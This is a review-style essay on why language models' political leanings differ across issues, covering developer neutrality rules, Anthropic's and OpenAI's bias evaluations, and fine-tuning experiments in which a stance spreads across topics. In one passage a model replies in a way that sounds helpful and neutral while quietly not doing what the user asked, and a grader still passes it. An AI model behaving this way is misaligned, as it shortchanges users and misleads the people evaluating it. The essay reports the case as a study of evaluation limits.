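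General aims and partisan learning predict different answers on issues where an aim conflicts with a party's usual position. Accuracy requires a model to say that human activity is warming the planet, but it doesn't settle whether to tax carbon. It also requires the model to report evidence awkward for the left, such as findings that rent control can reduce the supply of rental housing. Fairness should lead a model to defend a conservative Christian refused a job because of her religion as firmly as a gay applicant refused one because of his sexuality. General aims are the better explanation if a model's answers fit the aim in such cases, and partisan learning is the better explanation if they match the party's usual position instead.

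The limited evidence doesn't favour general aims as a complete explanation. Rozado found that models recommended rent control, which accuracy alone wouldn't lead them to do. The "truthful" reward models leaned further left on labour unions than on climate change, where accuracy should matter more.

The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on examples of fairness and harm avoidance with all political content removed, and the other on partisan answers. If the first copy became more progressive on discrimination but its position on the minimum wage didn't change, general aims like fairness could explain a model's lean on the first issue but not the second.

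Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, report an experiment close to the first half of this one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model a little further) on 50 questions and answers about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work. The answers read like professional personnel advice, but they traced individual complaints to structural causes and took the affected employee's perspective. The model then moved left on other political topics, about 90 percent as far as a copy trained on 200 left-wing answers about economics. On each topic, the two copies moved by similar amounts.

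The workplace answers were politically slanted too, so this isn't a pure test of fairness, but it suggests that the two explanations may not be fully separable. A model trained on material about fair treatment may also pick up other opinions that usually appear alongside it in the training text. If so, removing partisan examples wouldn't remove the lean, and weakening the fairness examples could make the model worse at recognising discrimination.

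### Rules on contested topics

Developers also write rules about politics, some of which name particular issues. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has used in training since early 2024, with reinforcement learning that rewards responses for being closer to these traits. One trait is that Claude should provide information or discuss different perspectives without taking sides on controversial topics such as abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice.

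Taxes, healthcare, welfare and the death penalty aren't on the list, but the list only gives examples, and another trait covers any complex issue on which reasonable people disagree. Still, training may affect the listed topics more than others. Suppose a model has a net stance of +0.6 on both abortion rights and a higher minimum wage. If a rule turns nine out of ten of its abortion answers into balanced ones, regardless of which side they took, its net stance on abortion rights falls to +0.06 while its stance on the minimum wage stays at +0.6. The model now looks cautious on abortion and progressive on economics, although it started with the same lean on both.

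Some results fit this explanation. Of the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues examined issue by issue, Claude gave the most conservative answers on abortion, but the survey had no option for the balanced answers that the rule asks for. Models from other companies also lean less on guns and immigration, which suggests that Anthropic's list isn't the main reason. The rules are public, but their effect on individual issues is largely conjectural.

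OpenAI relies on a broader rule. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In OpenAI's summary, models should avoid steering users with an agenda and default to objectivity. The company's evaluation penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Someone has to decide which issues meet that condition, and the decision can make a model's lean differ from issue to issue. If developers count abortion as contested but regard equal treatment of racial minorities as settled, a model will balance its answers on abortion and take a side on equal treatment.

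The companies' evaluations can miss such differences. Anthropic tests models with pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for the case for Democratic healthcare policy and the other for the Republican case. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued. In November 2025, the scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

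The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, an average of nine per topic, and weights every pair equally. If a score of 94 percent means a 6 percent failure rate, about 81 pairs fail. These could be spread thinly across the topics or include every pair on nine of them. A model can therefore score high and still lean strongly on a few issues. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't weight the topics by their importance in public debate.

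The result also depends on the grader's standard. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same test, it sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Under that standard, a model that politely avoided one side's requests on a single issue could pass.

OpenAI tests for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording the questions on each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It grades the answers for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, dismissal of the user's view and language that inflames that view. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions made models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. Like Anthropic,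 OpenAI gives no scores for separate issues in its post.

The US government has added outside pressure. An executive order of July 2025 bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and demands "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. These two aims can require different behaviour on the same subject. On climate change, truth seeking would mean saying plainly that the planet is warming, while neutrality would mean presenting both sides of a dispute about carbon taxes.

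Fortune (2025) reports that the procurement rules are forcing OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations three and four months after the order. But Anthropic's traits date from 2024, and the company had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, so the order didn't start that work. The order didn't remove the lean either. In the Washington Post test almost a year later, GPT-5.5 still gave mostly left-leaning answers. It is unknown whether the order has changed any model's stance on a particular issue.

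Rules are useful for correcting a single issue because developers can write them for specific topics. Developers can also avoid retraining by putting a rule in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic says its system prompt can make a substantial difference. But other companies that build products on Claude can write their own system prompts, so the same model may give balanced answers on abortion in Anthropic's app and one-sided answers elsewhere.

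### Changing one stance without moving the others

Experiments show that retraining a model on one subject often changes its answers on others. Graham and colleagues wrote 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and stayed on economics. GPT-4.1 moved right on criminal justice and the environment after training on the right-leaning answers, and left after training on the left-leaning ones. The shifts extended to everyday subjects such as holiday planning and food, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3.

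Even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right on other topics. A developer who made a model more balanced on taxes could therefore change its answers on policing without intending to.

Real profiles are uneven even though a lean spreads so easily from one subject to another, so something must also act on issues separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside the network for the source of both the spread and the unevenness. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models to the left and to the right on each of six topics, including crime, gender and the economy. Then they identified the neurons, the network's basic units, whose activity differed most between the left and right versions.

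About 4.35 percent of neurons differed on all six topics, and another 0.65 percent were specific to particular topics. The researchers then copied neuron activity from a right-leaning version into the original model while it wrote its answers. Copying the shared neurons moved answers on all the topics to the right, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly moved answers on that topic. So these models have both a general lean and some separate control over single issues. This evidence is causal because the researchers intervened directly, but it comes from models trained on deliberately partisan answers.

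Zhang and colleagues next tried to limit the spread by keeping the shared neurons fixed during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average movement on the other topics from 0.63 to 0.42 on their scale, or by about a third. They report a reduction of about 20 percent, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21. The benefit varied widely with the training topic. Movement elsewhere fell from 0.85 to 0.43 when they trained the model on crime, but only from 0.55 to 0.51 when they trained it on science.

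Graham and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The right-leaning version then differed significantly from the original on only two of ten other topics. The left-leaning version kept about half its shift and still differed on all ten.

Some of the variation between issues may be an accidental effect of fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to support coastal sports teams and another to support southern ones. Both copies' answers to political questions changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side.

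Prompts seem to change a model's politics more selectively than fine-tuning does. When Graham and colleagues put five of the right-leaning economics answers in GPT-4.1's instructions instead of training on them, its answers on economics moved nearly as far as with fine-tuning, but its answers on most other topics moved little. A developer who wants to change one stance may therefore affect others less with instructions than with retraining, although this experiment changed economics as a whole and not a single policy.

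Grok's right-leaning answers on trans rights may come from an intervention on that one issue, but this is only an inference. These experiments suggest that if xAI had fine-tuned Grok on that issue alone, its other stances would probably have moved right too. Many of its other answers still lean left, so an instruction about trans rights would fit the pattern better than fine-tuning.
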